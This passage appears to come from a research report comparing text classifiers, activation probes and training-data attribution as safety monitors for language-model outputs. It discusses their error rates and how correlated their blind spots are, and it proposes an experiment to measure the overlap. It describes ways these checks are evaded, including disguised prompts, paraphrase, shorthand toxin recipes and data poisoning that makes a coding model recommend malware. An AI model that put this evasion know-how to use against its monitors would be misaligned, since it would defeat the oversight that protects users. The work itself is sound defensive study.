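The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Each did better than the other on some kinds of prompt, so their errors cannot be identical. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the remaining 8 per cent to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

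Miss rates alone cannot show how much the errors overlap. If the two checks missed the disguised attacks independently, 8.8 per cent would get past both, but the figures in the table are compatible with any share from zero to 20.7 per cent.

Probes can also fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks inside very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues fixed most of this by scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score, but they report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

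### Classifiers that judge text as it streams

Chat services show a response while the model is still writing it, so an attribution check on the finished response would come too late unless the provider held the text back. Several recent classifiers instead check the response in parts.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases it only if it passes. Averaged over five benchmarks, its classifier caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of safe ones. In simulations at ordinary writing speeds, it added 36 milliseconds per response. Classifiers designed for complete responses can raise false alarms when given fragments. On the benchmark that included models' written reasoning, WildGuard wrongly flagged 45 per cent of safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly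 flagged 59 per cent.

The false alarm rate of 7.41 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, because safety benchmarks contain many borderline cases, while most real traffic is far from borderline.

Qwen3Guard, from the developers of the Qwen models, classifies every token and raises an alarm after two suspicious ones in a row. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest streaming version an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 81.1 out of 100 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the whole response. In about 86 per cent of a set of unsafe answers, the first alarm came in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. When responses included written reasoning, the classifier detected the problem within 128 tokens in only 66.8 per cent of cases. The report warns that paraphrase and disguise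 may defeat the classifier, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) finds that the streaming version relies too heavily on the meanings of individual tokens.

Published scores for classifiers also depend heavily on the test. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports an F1 score of 45.2 for Llama Guard 3 on SafeRLHF, a set of labelled responses. Yu and colleagues report 88.7 for the same classifier on a benchmark of the same name, presumably because they selected or labelled the cases differently.

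How the data is labelled matters even more for independence. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a classifier that reached an F1 score above 0.95 after reading 18 per cent of a response on average. They labelled the responses they had generated for its training and test data by a majority vote of three existing classifiers. If two of the three missed a harmful response, it counted as harmless. An attribution check that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm, and the test would not reveal the classifiers' shared blind spot.

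### The two approaches side by side

The table sets attribution beside text classifiers, with probes in a separate column because they need access to the model.

| | Text classifier | Activation probe | Attribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labelled examples, and the text | Labelled examples, and the model's activations | Model weights, training data and labels for clusters |
| Speed | Runs while the model writes | Runs while the model writes, at almost no cost | Needs an extra pass through the model, then a search that can take from under a second to hours |
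| Measured accuracy | Blocked 95% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in Sharma and colleagues' test | Let about 1.4% of attacks through in Cunningham and colleagues' test | No miss or false alarm rate for a chat model's live responses |
| New kinds of harm | Developers write new rules, generate examples and retrain | The same, with much cheaper retraining | Developers label more clusters, if the training data contains them |
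| Explanation | At most a category of harm | A score | The documents or clusters with the most influence |
| Who can run it | Anyone who can see the text | Anyone with the weights | The developer, or anyone if the model and its data are open |

Attribution's clearest advantage is that it can identify the training data behind a response. A classifier can label a response "non-violent illegal acts", but it can't identify the forum posts that led to it. A developer who knew the source could remove it before training the next model. This is useful even if the attribution scores arrive a day later, so it supports using attribution to investigate flagged responses rather than running it on every response.

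Classifiers are more accurate. In *DATE-LM*, WildGuard and Llama Guard generally did better than attribution methods even at finding unsafe training data, the task those methods were designed for. *DATE-LM* notes that such results raise questions about where attribution is truly necessary. But a less accurate check could still be useful if it caught harmful outputs that classifiers miss.

### Reasons to expect independent errors

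A text classifier gives a response the same verdict whoever wrote it, but attribution depends on how a particular model's training led to the response, so it can reveal dangers that the text does not. Suppose an attacker plants documents that teach a coding model to recommend a software package containing malware. The recommendation looks like any other, so a classifier that reads only the text has nothing to detect. The abnormal-pattern rule could still raise an alarm if the planted documents influence the recommendation far more than any other training data does. Hammoudeh and Lowd's success with poisoned classifiers suggests that this is possible in principle.

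Attribution also doesn't need a list of forbidden topics, whereas the constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers covers only the harms that someone thought to include. Developers could label training documents by origin, for example marking everything from a forum that the police had shut down. A response that drew heavily on the forum would then raise an alarm even if nobody had listed its subject. The abnormal-pattern rule doesn't need those labels either.

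### Reasons to expect shared errors

Labelling by origin is slow and leaves out dangerous documents on ordinary websites. With billions of documents, developers would probably use a classifier to find the dangerous clusters, much as Pan and colleagues used Llama Guard to find unsafe examples. If this classifier didn't recognise toxin recipes in laboratory shorthand, it would leave the cluster of those recipes unlabelled. If the model then wrote a recipe in the same shorthand, the output classifier would miss it because of the wording, and the attribution check would miss it because the source had no label.

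Attribution uses gradients from the monitored model, which depend on the model's activations, so it relies on much of the same information as probes. If the model processes a disguised recipe as if it were about cooking, both may fail. A check that compares the response with stored cluster averages is even closer to a probe, since it amounts to a linear classifier on the gradient.

Filtering the training data creates a further problem, because better filtering leaves fewer dangerous documents for an attribution check to trace outputs to. Suppose the data contains 1,000 dangerous documents, and the developer uses a classifier to remove 950 of them before training. The model can still learn from the other 50, but the classifier has classified all of them as harmless. If the developer used the same classifier to label clusters, the attribution check would have no dangerous clusters to match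 outputs against.

The developer could keep the 950 removed documents and compute their gradients with the finished model. But the model never trained on them, so the check would become a similarity detector like GradSafe.

How independent the errors would be depends on the harm. Attribution and a text classifier should make quite different errors on planted behaviour that looks innocent, but the labels, the disguises and the filtering all make their errors more correlated when the harm is a toxin recipe.

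### Measuring the overlap

None of the classifier or attribution studies above measures how often the two approaches miss the same harmful responses. The averages in *DATE-LM* don't show whether WildGuard and the attribution methods missed the same examples, and those examples were training data rather than live responses. The correlation Cunningham and colleagues found involves a probe, not attribution.

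The experiment would not be hard to design:

1. Choose an open model whose training data is available, and collect harmful and harmless responses from it, including disguised ones and some that come from planted data.
2. Have people label the responses under one written policy, without seeing either check's verdict.
3. Build two versions of the attribution check, one with clusters labelled by a classifier and one with clusters labelled by people or by origin.
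4. Set every check to the same false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.
5. Count the harmful responses that both checks catch, that only one catches and that neither catches.

The second step needs a single policy because classifiers disagree about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that WildGuard fits one benchmark's rules well and is much too strict for another's. Without a common policy, such disagreements would look like independent errors.

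The key measurement is the share of the classifier's misses that attribution catches. The errors are independent if attribution catches the same share of the harmful responses that the classifier catches. With 1,000 harmful responses and the miss rates used earlier, the classifier would miss 50. Attribution should catch about 40 of those 50 if the errors are independent and about 14 if their correlation is 0.3. Chance would usually change either count by no more than about six, so the experiment could easily distinguish the two cases.

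Measuring the false alarm rate requires a larger sample. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, 100,000 harmless responses would produce about 50 false alarms. Computing the gradients for these responses would take less than two hours with a model of 8 billion parameters and the processor assumed in the section on cost, but preparing the training clusters would take much longer.

The researchers should also run a probe and a second text classifier on the same responses, because attribution has to outperform these additions, which take less compute. They should then repeat the test with paid attackers who can see the verdicts from both attribution and the original classifier and search for responses that pass both.
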